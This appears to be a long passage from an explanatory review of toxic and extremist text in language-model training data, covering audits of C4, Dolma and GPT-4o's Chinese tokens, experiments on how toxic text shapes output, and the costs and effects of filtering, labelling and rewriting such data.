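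The choice of threshold alone can change the measured share more than any plausible change in the web. Luccioni and Viviano classed 17.78 percent of pages from a single crawl as containing hateful terms if one term was enough, 6.38 percent of the same pages if they required three, and 1.16 percent if they required ten.

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, show that the amount of extremist text found in web training data depends heavily on the definition and the classifier. They drew 200,000 documents at random from Dolma and asked four language models to find extremist texts under three definitions. Under the British government's definition, which centres on attacks on rights and democracy, the models flagged between 195 and 587 documents. Under the extremism researcher J. M. Berger's definition, which centres on hostility towards an out-group, they flagged between 301 and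 1,356. One of the models, Llama 3.3, flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than when it was told to accept any of the three, which is inconsistent because any document that meets Berger's definition should also count in the second case.

The results were closer together after another model, GPT-4o mini, checked them. It confirmed 150 to 225 documents under the British definition and 176 to 286 under Berger's, or roughly 0.1 percent of the sample. Mattheis, who studies extremism, then read 30 of the confirmed texts. She classed ten as extremist and six as hate speech without an extremist narrative. The others included news reports and political arguments from places whose context she didn't know.

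Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they had no good way to count the extremist documents that the models missed. But it is a lower bound only if the models missed more extremist documents than they wrongly confirmed, and if only a third of the confirmed texts are extremist, false positives may have inflated the estimate considerably. Either way, Dolma contains a great deal of extremist text, since even a small fraction of a percent of such a large dataset is many documents.

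The figures also use different units, since the one for GPT-1's books is a share of sentences and the others are shares of documents. Perspective may not have scored whole documents, given its limit of 501 characters. A model learns from tokens, so a long toxic page affects it more than a short one, but the audits count each as one page. Establishing a trend would require running the same detector, with the same threshold, on similar samples from several years' crawls.

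### What a blocklist wrongly removes and what it misses

C4's blocklist removed a much larger share of tokens than of pages. It removed 30 million pages, 7.6 percent of those that had passed the other filters, and shrank the dataset from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21 percent. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430.

One reason is probably that a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose one word in 5,000 is on the list and these words occur at random. A 400-word page would then have an 8 percent chance of being removed, and a 1,400-word page a 24 percent chance. The filter is therefore biased against long documents, whatever their subject, since a single listed word is enough to remove even a novel. It also keeps short insults that contain no listed words.

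Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist also disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including text in African American English and text that discusses LGBTQ+ identities. Stranisci and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts.

The audit by Mendu and colleagues contains a hint of the same problem. Topical pages about hate, ideology, illegal activity and self-harm were roughly twice as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, but topical pages about sex made up 0.5 percent of both. If C4's other filters had increased the share of sex education and similar pages as much as they did for the other subjects, that share would be about 1 percent in C4. The blocklist may have removed the rest. This evidence is only circumstantial, because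 the audit did not compare C4 with and without its blocklist.

Stranisci and colleagues tested the blocklist again, along with three other filters, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99.3 percent of those that mentioned Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 percent. The choice of filter therefore affects which groups' mentions are removed. The percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show what share of all sentences about a group the blocklist would remove.

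C4's blocklist seems to help a good deal against pornography, since toxic sexual pages are about a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl. But toxic pages about hate and violence are no rarer in C4 (0.3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in Common Crawl). C4's other filters also removed many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else, so these percentages may understate the blocklist's effect on hate. Still, a word list misses implicit toxicity, such as a racist argument without slurs.

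Other filters miss such text too. Stranisci and colleagues gave 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters to MD-Judge, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. It flagged 2,948 of them, about 1.1 percent, as toxic or biased. Some of these are probably false alarms. Two student annotators reviewed a sample of sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those that MD-Judge or two similar models had flagged. The sample overrepresented disputed cases, so this figure can't be used to correct the 1.1 percent.

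A developer who only wants to reduce pornography could reasonably use a blocklist, which is fast and needs little compute. It is a poor choice for anyone who also wants the model to give informed answers about sexual health or write well about gay people. Determining whether removing toxic pages makes the finished model less toxic requires experiments that vary the training data.

### What developers disclose about filtering

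Developers of open datasets publish their filters and often the text itself, so outsiders can check the results. Dodge and colleagues host versions of C4 with and without the blocklist applied. Dolma's toxicity classifier is public, and Falcon's developers explained that they removed adult sites by web address. OpenAI disclosed the list of Reddit communities it excluded for GPT-2.

A developer can disclose how it filtered its training data without disclosing what remains. Perspective scored 4.4 percent of the documents in WebText at 0.5 or more for sexual content, despite OpenAI's exclusions. Gehman and colleagues could find this out only because they could examine the dataset. OpenAI has not released the training data for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so researchers have had to look for indirect evidence.

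### Evidence from OpenAI's Chinese vocabulary

Some of that evidence is in the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens that software cuts text into. Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. In English, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", which might later merge with "e". A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in that body of text.

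Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two Chinese characters, of which there are over 1,600. A team of Chinese speakers labelled them, searching the web for any whose meaning was unclear. One token, which translates as "green grass", turned out to be the name of pornographic software. The team classed 219 tokens (13.2 percent) as adult content and 459 (27.7 percent) as online gambling. GPT-5 still used this vocabulary in August 2025.

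The corresponding share for all kinds of spam and oddities was 46.6 percent for GPT-4o, but only 1.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17 percent for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The Qwen and DeepSeek figures include some false positives, because the automatic detector counted terms such as "sex life" and "sexual disease" as adult content. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens, which Zhang and colleagues take as a possible sign of clean training data. It may also have had few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's vocabulary, which incorporates 100,000 tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer, has only about 104 such tokens, judging by the percentages in the paper.

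To get from tokens to training data, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that byte-pair encoding tends to add common tokens early. A token's position in the vocabulary, i, therefore gives a rough idea of its frequency, F. They fitted this relationship on open datasets whose contents they could count:

F(i) = e^a × i^b

Here a and b are constants, and b is negative because later tokens are rarer. They then applied the formula to token 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that the name made up 0.000085 percent of the text. In Common Crawl pages that mention her, the name makes up about 1/6,000 of the text. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of about 0.5 percent for the share of such pages in the data.

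As a check, Zhang and colleagues mixed pages about the actress into the Pile, an open dataset, at a rate of 0.5 percent and built a new vocabulary from it. Her name became token 181,497, close to its position in OpenAI's vocabulary. Higher or lower rates gave clearly different positions. They also tested the general method on the Chinese part of mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, where they could count the polluted text directly. The method's estimate of 3.13 percent was the right order of magnitude but about 46 percent higher than the true figure of 2.14 percent.

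It isn't clear what the 0.5 percent in the estimate for GPT-4o is a share of. In one place Zhang and colleagues describe it as a share of the Chinese training data, and their formula divides by Chinese text only, but in the experiment with the Pile they mixed the pages into a whole dataset at that rate. If Chinese text is a small part of OpenAI's data, 0.5 percent of it is much less than 0.5 percent of the whole.

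Their most striking comparison also looks wrong. They say the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", but the two tokens are at positions 185,946 and 188,633, so the formula should give them almost the same frequency. Most of this difference seems to come from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

More fundamentally, developers needn't build the vocabulary from the text they use for pretraining. DeepSeek, for example, built one from a 24-gigabyte sample. OpenAI could have used unfiltered pages for the vocabulary and removed the spam before it trained the model. GPT-4o's trouble with these tokens would fit that explanation, since a model trained on many gambling advertisements should be able to repeat phrases from them. GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7 percent of the tokens, compared with 88.0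 percent of normal Chinese tokens, and could repeat only 54.2 percent when asked, compared with 96.0 percent of normal ones.

Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the model saw the spam in pretraining but not in the later stages. As evidence, they note that the model tends to answer one polluted token with related ones, which suggests that it learned to associate them. They also found a Chinese news page in mC4 with ordinary reporting in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, where one gambling phrase appears 67 times. A filter that removes gambling or pornography sites by address would miss such a page. The vocabulary is therefore good evidence that OpenAI collected a lot of Chinese gambling and pornography spam, but only weak evidence of how much of it GPT-4o was trained on.

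## How toxic training text carries into a model's output

Toxic pages make up only a few percent of the web datasets audited so far. Yet early base models trained on such data produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of harmless prompts when each prompt was sampled 25 times. The repeated sampling explains part of the gap. The rest arises because a model learns which continuations follow which contexts, and some contexts occur mostly in toxic text.

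### Why a small share of toxic text is enough

Suppose 2 percent of training texts are toxic, and an opening such as a sneer at somebody's intelligence is 100 times as common in toxic texts as in others. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text with this opening is toxic are 100 × 2/98, or about 2 to 1, so about 67 percent of texts that open this way are toxic.

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce these shares. Say that toxic continuations follow a context with frequency q in the training data, and that the model gives them probability p. Its average loss on this choice is:

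−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q, so the ideal predictor produces toxic text 67 percent of the time after the sneer. Real models only approximate this, because most long contexts occur just once in the data and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

To generalise well, a model has to pick up what sort of text it is continuing. A good predictor behaves roughly as if it were computing:

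P(next token | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next token | source, context)

A language model's predictions combine what it learned from different kinds of source, such as encyclopaedias, product reviews and forum quarrels. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text from many sources, with a label at the start of each passage to show where it came from. The trained model continued the same words differently under different labels. "A knife" led to a frightening scene under the label for horror stories, and to a satisfied customer's comments under the label for reviews. The model can also be used to calculate which label makes a given text most probable, which gives a rough idea of the part of the training data that the text resembles.

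Most language models have no such labels, so they rely on the text itself. A slur or a taunt in the style of a forum quarrel can have the same effect as a label.

### Five models and 100,000 openings

The founding experiment on this is the one by Gehman and colleagues. Earlier researchers had tested models with 60 template sentences about majority and minority groups, or with nonsense strings that set off abuse from GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues instead used openings that people had really written on the web, about 12 tokens long on average. Perspective rated 21,744 of them toxic and 77,272 non-toxic. The table shows the toxicity probability over 25 samples:

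| Model | Training text | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked on Reddit | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL with a web label | Many sources | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL with a Wikipedia label | Same model as above | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Each model had the same weights whichever opening it received, so the openings must have caused the difference between the last two columns. Prompting can show that context changes how often a given model writes toxic text, but it can't show where the model acquired the ability.

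Differences between models hint that toxic training text makes output more toxic. When Gehman and colleagues generated text without a prompt, GPT-1 reached high toxicity scores in fewer tries than the other models, and its training books were unusually toxic by Perspective's standard. This is only a correlation, and the models also differed in design, in the rest of their training data, and in the symbol used to start generation, which was a full stop for GPT-1. Size seems to matter little, since GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in the test and behaved almost identically.

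These models are all obsolete, but researchers still use the openings. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses only the subset flagged as challenging, on the grounds that base models' toxicity on the rest is already low. Gehman and colleagues had found that all five models produced at least one output that scored 0.9 after each of 1,225 openings, just over 1 percent of the total.

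### Learned style or memorised passages

A toxic output could be a passage the model has memorised word for word or new text in a style it has learned. The distinction matters because a developer could deal with recitation by deleting or blocking particular passages. Gehman and colleagues mention memorisation as a possible reason toxicity persists, but they didn't test it.

Their data do support an indirect argument against recitation as the main explanation. In the original web sentences, the toxicity of the first and second halves was slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.08), so a model that recited those sentences should have been, if anything, slightly less toxic after toxic openings. CTRL is the best test because its training data included a version of the dataset that the openings came from, and it was far more toxic after toxic openings (0.85) than after non-toxic ones (0.50). The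 negative correlation probably results from how the researchers selected the sentences, because a sentence that is toxic overall but has a mild first half must have a toxic second half. The argument still holds, since it depends only on the correlation within these sentences.

Some outputs may contain memorised phrases. A four-word insult that appears thousands of times online, for example, is both a memorised phrase and part of a style the model has learned.

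Models can also repeat words from the prompt. GPT-2 was somewhat more likely to swear if the prompt contained swearing (r = 0.169), and Gehman and colleagues suggest that such copying may help toxicity spread from prompt to output. The correlation is weak, accounting for less than 3 percent of the variance. GPT-2 also tended to repeat identity words, more so for "woman", "gay" and "black" (r = 0.13) than for "man", "straight" and "white" (r = 0.08). Perspective has tended to give higher toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions minorities, so some of the GPT-2 output that it scored as toxic may only have repeated an identity word.

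### Training GPT-2 further on clean or toxic text

The best evidence in the study that training text causes toxic output comes from an experiment in which Gehman and colleagues changed the text. They took the least toxic 2 percent of documents in OpenWebText, with an average score of 0.021, and the most toxic 2 percent, with an average of 0.591. Each set had about 150,000 documents. They then continued GPT-2's pretraining on one set or the other, passing through it three times. These are the toxicity probabilities:

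| GPT-2 | No opening | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| After more non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| After more toxic text | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The two retrained models started from the same weights and were trained with the same procedure on the same amount of text, so the choice of documents must have caused the difference between them. Damage to the model is not a plausible explanation, because both versions predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before.

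Further training alone does not seem to make the difference either. In a related test, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a random sample of documents, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, and then asked for text with the non-toxic label. This only lowered the probabilities to 0.84 after toxic openings and 0.44 after non-toxic ones.

We can estimate the share of individual outputs that were toxic from the first column. Its samples all have the same starting point, so the earlier problem of prompts with unequal risks doesn't arise. If p is the share of toxic outputs, the toxicity probability is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. This gives a p of 1.6 percent for the original GPT-2, 0.4 percent after training on clean text and 10 percent after training on toxic text. The original model's 1.6 percent is of the same order as the share of toxic documents in its training data, 4.3 percent. A lower figure is expected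 because outputs were at most 20 tokens long, and most 20-token stretches of a toxic document are probably harmless.

The documents had much less effect after toxic openings. Even after training on some of the cleanest text on the web, GPT-2 produced toxic text within 25 tries for 59 percent of the toxic openings. Gehman and colleagues ask whether a model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining data, and suggest that toxic examples may be especially salient and so harder to unlearn.

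A simpler explanation is that the clean set gave GPT-2 almost no examples of how to continue an insult politely. No document in the set scored above 0.032, so it can hardly have contained any abusive openings. GPT-2 learned a lot about how harmless text continues, but it still had only its original training to draw on when continuing an insult. Testing this would require a third set of documents, in which people respond calmly to abuse.

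The experiment has two weaknesses. Perspective both selected the documents and scored the outputs, so GPT-2 may partly have learned to avoid whatever Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless text in African American English. The clean and toxic documents presumably also differed in subject. If the clean set was full of software manuals, for instance, the model may have become less toxic because it wrote more about software.

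The experiment shows that text added at the end of training can make a model more or less toxic. This makes it very plausible that toxic pages in the original GPT-2's training data had the same sort of effect, but the experiment did not measure that effect. To do that, researchers would have to leave those pages out from the start.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, did something similar with whole datasets. They trained a small model with 125 million parameters on eight datasets, then trained it again without each one in turn, for the same number of steps. They defined a dataset's influence as:

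Influence = loss on test text without the dataset − loss on test text with all eight

A dataset has a positive influence if it made the test text more probable. When the test text was toxic statements about minorities, the two most influential datasets were one from Common Crawl and the book collection on which OpenAI had trained GPT-1. The book collection's influence supports the suspicion that it contributed to GPT-1's toxicity.

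The evidence is causal, but it concerns entire datasets, and leaving out all the books removes much more than the toxic text in them. Isonuma and Titov also measured the probability their model assigned to toxic statements written by another model, not how often it generated such statements itself. Their model was very small, even by 2024 standards.

### A Wikipedia label and an abusive opening

CTRL with its Wikipedia label had a clearly lower expected maximum toxicity than the other models when it generated text without a prompt, but it was nearly as toxic as the rest when given prompts. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because, they write, the model "was trained on just Wikipedia".

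That statement is mistaken and conflicts with their own description of the model elsewhere in the paper. There is only one CTRL model, which Keskar and colleagues trained on 140 gigabytes of text that included Wikipedia in four languages, news, Amazon reviews, OpenWebText and posts from 45 Reddit communities. The Wikipedia label prompts this model to write in the style of Wikipedia, but its weights reflect all of its training text. The model's toxic output is therefore no evidence that Wikipedia alone can make a model toxic.

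When CTRL is given the Wikipedia label with no opening, the label is its only clue to the kind of text that should follow, and Wikipedia articles are rarely abusive. An opening gives it a dozen or so more tokens to go on, and an abusive one can outweigh the label. Suppose the label makes toxic text 20 times less likely and an abusive opening makes it 500 times more likely. If the two effects multiply, toxic text is still 25 times as likely as it would be with neither. CTRL would seldom have seen the Wikipedia label followed by a forum rant in training, but it can handle unfamiliar combinations. For example, Keskar and colleagues gave it an opening in French with the label of a Reddit politics community, although they had found no such text in its training data.

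Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) confirm the first half of this account in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained two models with 1.6 billion parameters each, one on ordinary web text and the other on text that mostly had its web address at the top. They sampled 4,096 passages from each model without a prompt, then another 4,096 with Wikipedia's address as a prefix. The prefix lowered the average toxicity of both models' output, as measured by the classifier Detoxify. The effect was larger for the model trained with addresses, whose average toxicity with the prefix was several times lower than the ordinary model's without it.

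The ordinary model responded to the address even though nobody had trained it to treat an address as a label. Presumably Wikipedia's address appeared in the text of many pages it was trained on, and it learned to associate the address with a certain style. Gao and colleagues did not test what happens when an abusive opening follows the address, so their results don't confirm the second half of the account.

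### Newer base models and a broader definition of harm

Mendu and colleagues ran a test like Gehman's on six base models from 2024, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Their benchmark, HAVOC, consists of 10,376 openings from the web pages in their audit. To make each opening, they prompted a language model to extract a passage related to a known harm, then prompted it again to choose where to cut the passage to maximise the risk of a toxic continuation. Each of the six models wrote 200 tokens per opening with greedy decoding. GPT-4o, using the TTP prompt, then labelled each opening alone and again with its completion.

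On average across the models, 26.7 percent of completions counted as harmful. The figure was 76 percent when the opening was toxic and 12 percent when it was safe or topical. Results were fairly similar across the models, which again suggests that model size makes little difference.

The overall figure of 26.7 percent depends heavily on the mix of openings. The models scored about 76 percent on toxic openings and 12 percent on the others, which implies that about 23 percent of the openings were toxic. With equal numbers of each, the same models would have scored about 44 percent. Mendu and colleagues also chose the passages, and where to cut them, for their riskiness, so 26.7 percent is a poor guide to how often a base model would produce harmful text in ordinary use.

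The labels are also a problem, because GPT-4o labeled the opening and the completion together. A toxic opening could make the whole text count as toxic even if the model had added something harmless. This probably inflates the figure of 76 percent but can't account for all of it, since GPT-4o labeled the combined text non-toxic for about a quarter of the toxic openings. In one example, the opening recommends deceiving a man with a fake pregnancy test, and the model continues with a warning about the consequences.

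The same problem can affect openings that count as harmless. Another example begins with claims that microwaved food causes cancer, which GPT-4o labelled as topical. The model added an irrelevant sentence about European women being reserved, and the label changed to toxic. Neither half is abusive, so this definition of toxicity covers much more than rude or hateful language. Even among human-written web pages, GPT-4o missed about a fifth of the toxic ones, and Mendu and colleagues don't report separately checking its accuracy on machine-written completions.

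The results by subject were:

| Subject | After toxic openings | After safe or topical openings | All openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 65% | 7% | 3.7% |
| Ideology | 61% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Sexual content | 80% | 11% | 8.0% |
| Illegal activity | 74% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Self-harm | 72% | 15% | 6.3% |

(The first two columns of percentages probably cover only openings related to each subject, because some of the figures for safe or topical openings are higher than the overall 12 percent.)

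Sexual content ranks first after toxic openings and overall, while self-harm does after safe or topical openings. Sexual content was also the largest toxic category in the audit of Common Crawl, but this is weak evidence of a link between the two results. The developers of these models filtered their data in ways the audit doesn't cover, and the overall ranking also depends on how many sexual openings the benchmark contains. GPT-4o is also better at recognising toxic sexual pages than toxic pages about hate and violence, which alone could produce much of the gap between 80 and 65 percent.

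To find out how the training data affect these results, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Mendu and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Wording, syntax and instruction tuning

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained further to follow requests. They used toxic and non-toxic prompts from an existing test set and scored the outputs with Perspective. They report these toxicity probabilities:

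| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

Instruction tuning lowered every figure, but toxic prompts still made toxic output far more likely. The base models, though much newer than GPT-2, were at least as prone to continue toxic prompts with toxic text, although the percentages aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear how many outputs they sampled per prompt. They also describe the toxicity probability as an average toxicity score, which can't be right, because the base version of Llama would then have an average of 0.99 and an expected maximum of 0.84. The percentages are more likely shares of prompts or outputs that passed some threshold.

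Researchers who read a selection of the toxic outputs found that the kind of toxicity usually carried over from the prompt. Insulting prompts tended to lead to insults, and sexual prompts to sexual text. This would be expected if models learn particular styles from their training data and use the context to choose between them.

In the rest of the study, Zhang and colleagues looked for the words and sentence structures that set off toxic output. They used layered integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to the output by gradually changing the token's internal representation from a neutral baseline to its actual value. They then sorted the tokens into a more influential and a less influential group. Nouns were the largest class among the influential tokens in the prompts, at 25 percent, followed by verbs at 14 percent. Some of the nouns referred to minorities.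 The most common syntactic role was the root, the word on which the rest of a sentence depends, usually its main verb. Roots made up 34 percent of the influential tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that short, direct sentences, such as commands, make toxic output more likely, especially when combined with nouns for particular people or groups. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they analysed only prompts whose outputs scored 0.8 or more and didn't compare them with prompts that led to harmless text. Nouns are common in almost any English text, and nearly every sentence has a grammatical root, so the same analysis of harmless outputs might have given similar percentages.

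Even with such a comparison group, the result would be a correlation, because people who write abuse may prefer short sentences. A causal test would change each prompt's grammar but keep its meaning, for instance by turning a command into a long subordinate clause, and measure whether the model's output became less toxic.

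## What changes when toxic text is removed from the training data or added to it

Gehman and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by training it further on clean documents, but it had already learned from toxic ones. Developers who filter their data before pretraining hope to prevent that learning. If abuse is rare in the training data, the model should give it a low probability in most contexts, and nobody can easily bring out an ability the model never acquired.

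Filtering the training data looks especially attractive for models with public weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can screen replies before anyone reads them, but people who download a model can leave out the screen. Arnett, Jones and colleagues argue in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) that developers of such models therefore have to build safety into the training, starting with the data.

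Pretraining a new model for every version of the data is expensive, so the models in experiments on filtering are small.

### The price of a toxicity filter

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. For the toxicity experiments on C4, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those that scored above a threshold. Their version of C4 had not been filtered with the usual blocklist, so it contained more toxic text.

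They then fine-tuned each model in the same way on about 30 question-answering datasets. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from pretraining. The table shows the average change compared with the model trained on all the text:

| Documents removed | Text remaining | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
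| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The model in the last row, whose training data excluded the *least* toxic documents, was the best at recognising it. A company building a moderation tool therefore has a reason to keep toxic text in its training data.

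The losses in question answering are harder to explain, since few of the questions have anything to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may have had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because performance rose when the filter in the last row removed 8 percent of the text. It also rose, by 0.7 percent, when they used a filter for low-quality writing that removed 54 percent.

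The toxicity filter more likely removed useful documents. At a threshold of 0.5, it discarded 24 percent of the text, whereas Mendu and colleagues classed only about 4 percent of pages in the raw crawl as toxic, even though their definition was broader. Toxic documents in C4 were also about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality. In the Pile, the other dataset in the study, books had the most toxic and sexual content but were among the best-written text.

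Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. When they removed the collection of web pages linked on Reddit, about 7 percent of the data, the model's toxicity after non-toxic openings fell from 45.4 to 42.1 percent. After toxic openings, it fell only from 88.9 to 88.0 percent. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern after further training on clean text.

### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

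A developer could avoid some of these losses by keeping the toxic text and marking it as toxic. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested this at NVIDIA in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut their corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. Their MEDA method put a rough toxicity score in front of some passages, while their INST method used a short sentence that described the passage as toxic or non-toxic.

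INST labelled 90 percent of the passages that scored at least 0.5 and 90 percent of those that scored below 0.1. About 65 percent of the data had no label, so the models also learned from ordinary text. For comparison, Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models on data in which they had replaced every passage scoring at least 0.5, about 4 percent of the total, with a non-toxic one. These are the toxicity probabilities over 25 samples:

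| Training data | Models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters | Model with 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.35–0.37 | 0.35 |
| Toxic passages replaced | 0.29–0.31 | 0.28 |
| INST, no label before the opening | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30 |
| INST, non-toxic label before the opening | 0.14–0.15 | 0.11 |

With the non-toxic label, INST reduced toxicity probability by 61 percent on average in the smaller models, and MEDA reduced it by 54 percent. Without a label, INST reduced it by only 5 to 10 percent, less than replacing the toxic passages did. Labelled training data thus mostly gives the developer a way to control the output through the prompt, much like CTRL's source labels, and anyone who can write the prompt can use the toxic label instead. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make the models write toxic text.

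The 61 percent may also overstate the effect of the labelled training, because Prabhumoye and colleagues report no test in which the ordinary model received the same sentence before the opening. An ordinary model might have responded to that sentence too, as Gao and colleagues' model did to Wikipedia's address.

The comparison with filtering depends on how much a developer filters. When Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA lowered the filter's toxicity cut-off to 0.35 for one of the small models, toxicity probability fell from 0.36 to 0.23, with no loss on general language tasks. This conflicts somewhat with the losses Longpre and colleagues found, perhaps because the NVIDIA team replaced the text it removed. In another test, the NVIDIA team removed 2.5 percent of documents without replacing them, and the model got 1 percent worse at general tasks and 8 percent worse at detecting offensive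 text.

That last figure deserves little weight because the smaller models in the main experiment could barely detect offensive text. Their AUCs were about 50 to 57 percent, where guessing gives 50. The 8.3-billion-parameter model's AUC rose from 54.7 to 61.0 percent when clean passages replaced the toxic ones. Whether filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse may therefore depend on what the developer replaces the toxic text with.

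### Old books and rewritten hate speech

Toxic text is easy to replace when there is plenty of clean text of the same kind, but Arnett and colleagues had a limited supply for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, much of it from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. Deleting every page with an outdated view of women or foreigners could remove a large part of that supply.

Filters made for the web also work badly on this material. The classifier that Arnett and colleagues tried tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters, and it was oversensitive to words such as "army" and "fear". Scanning errors cause further mistakes. Blocklists work badly too, because in one set of historical newspapers the word "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

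They therefore had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, and trained their own classifier, Celadon, on some of the rated passages. In most of the collections, fewer than 5 percent of passages scored above 0 for any one kind of prejudice. Violence was more common, partly because the model flagged almost any description of it. However, the researchers labelled only 15 passages themselves to check Llama's ratings.

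Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and using a language model to rewrite the most toxic ones. The warnings resemble INST's labels, so they may have little effect unless the trained model also receives a cue for harmless text. Rewriting avoids this problem because it removes the toxic wording before training.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tested rewriting on a dataset of hateful statements. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite each statement without the toxicity. To help it, they trained a smaller model on the hateful originals and compared the two models' predictions at every token. Where the smaller model gave a token a higher probability, their software made the larger one less likely to choose it. They generated several versions of each statement and kept the one with the best combined score:

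Score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

Here λ was 0.5, so a version that scored 0.1 for toxicity and 0.8 for similarity would get 0.85. They then fine-tuned four older models on the rewritten statements. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18, and Llama 2's from 0.59 to 0.16. (The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting point as 0.42, but in the results that is the figure for two rival methods.) Toxicity about disability, which the rewritten statements didn't cover, also fell, from 0.40 to 0.19 for GPT2-XL.

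Some of this improvement may come from less varied or less fluent writing. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and Llama 2's output became much less fluent. If a model's 25 samples resemble one another, it has fewer real chances to produce something toxic. The same classifier, Detoxify, also selected the rewritten statements and scored the models, which favours the method.

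More importantly for the argument that filtering works, all four models had already been pretrained on ordinary data. Shao and colleagues say that developers can also use rewritten text for pretraining, but their experiment shows only that fine-tuning on it changes what an existing model writes. It doesn't show that a model pretrained on such text would be unable to write abuse.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

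Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the opposite approach and added toxic text. They cited earlier evidence that training after pretraining suppresses a model's toxicity without removing its ability to produce it. They reasoned that if the ability remains anyway, it may be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly, so that developers can suppress it without damaging anything else.

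Their argument relies on how a model stores concepts. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

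Entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical language have a dot product of 0.6. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 6 units away from medical language, so the model may get worse at writing about illness.

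Li and colleagues first studied this in tiny artificial models that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With N features and M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least:

√((N − M)/((N − 1) × M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

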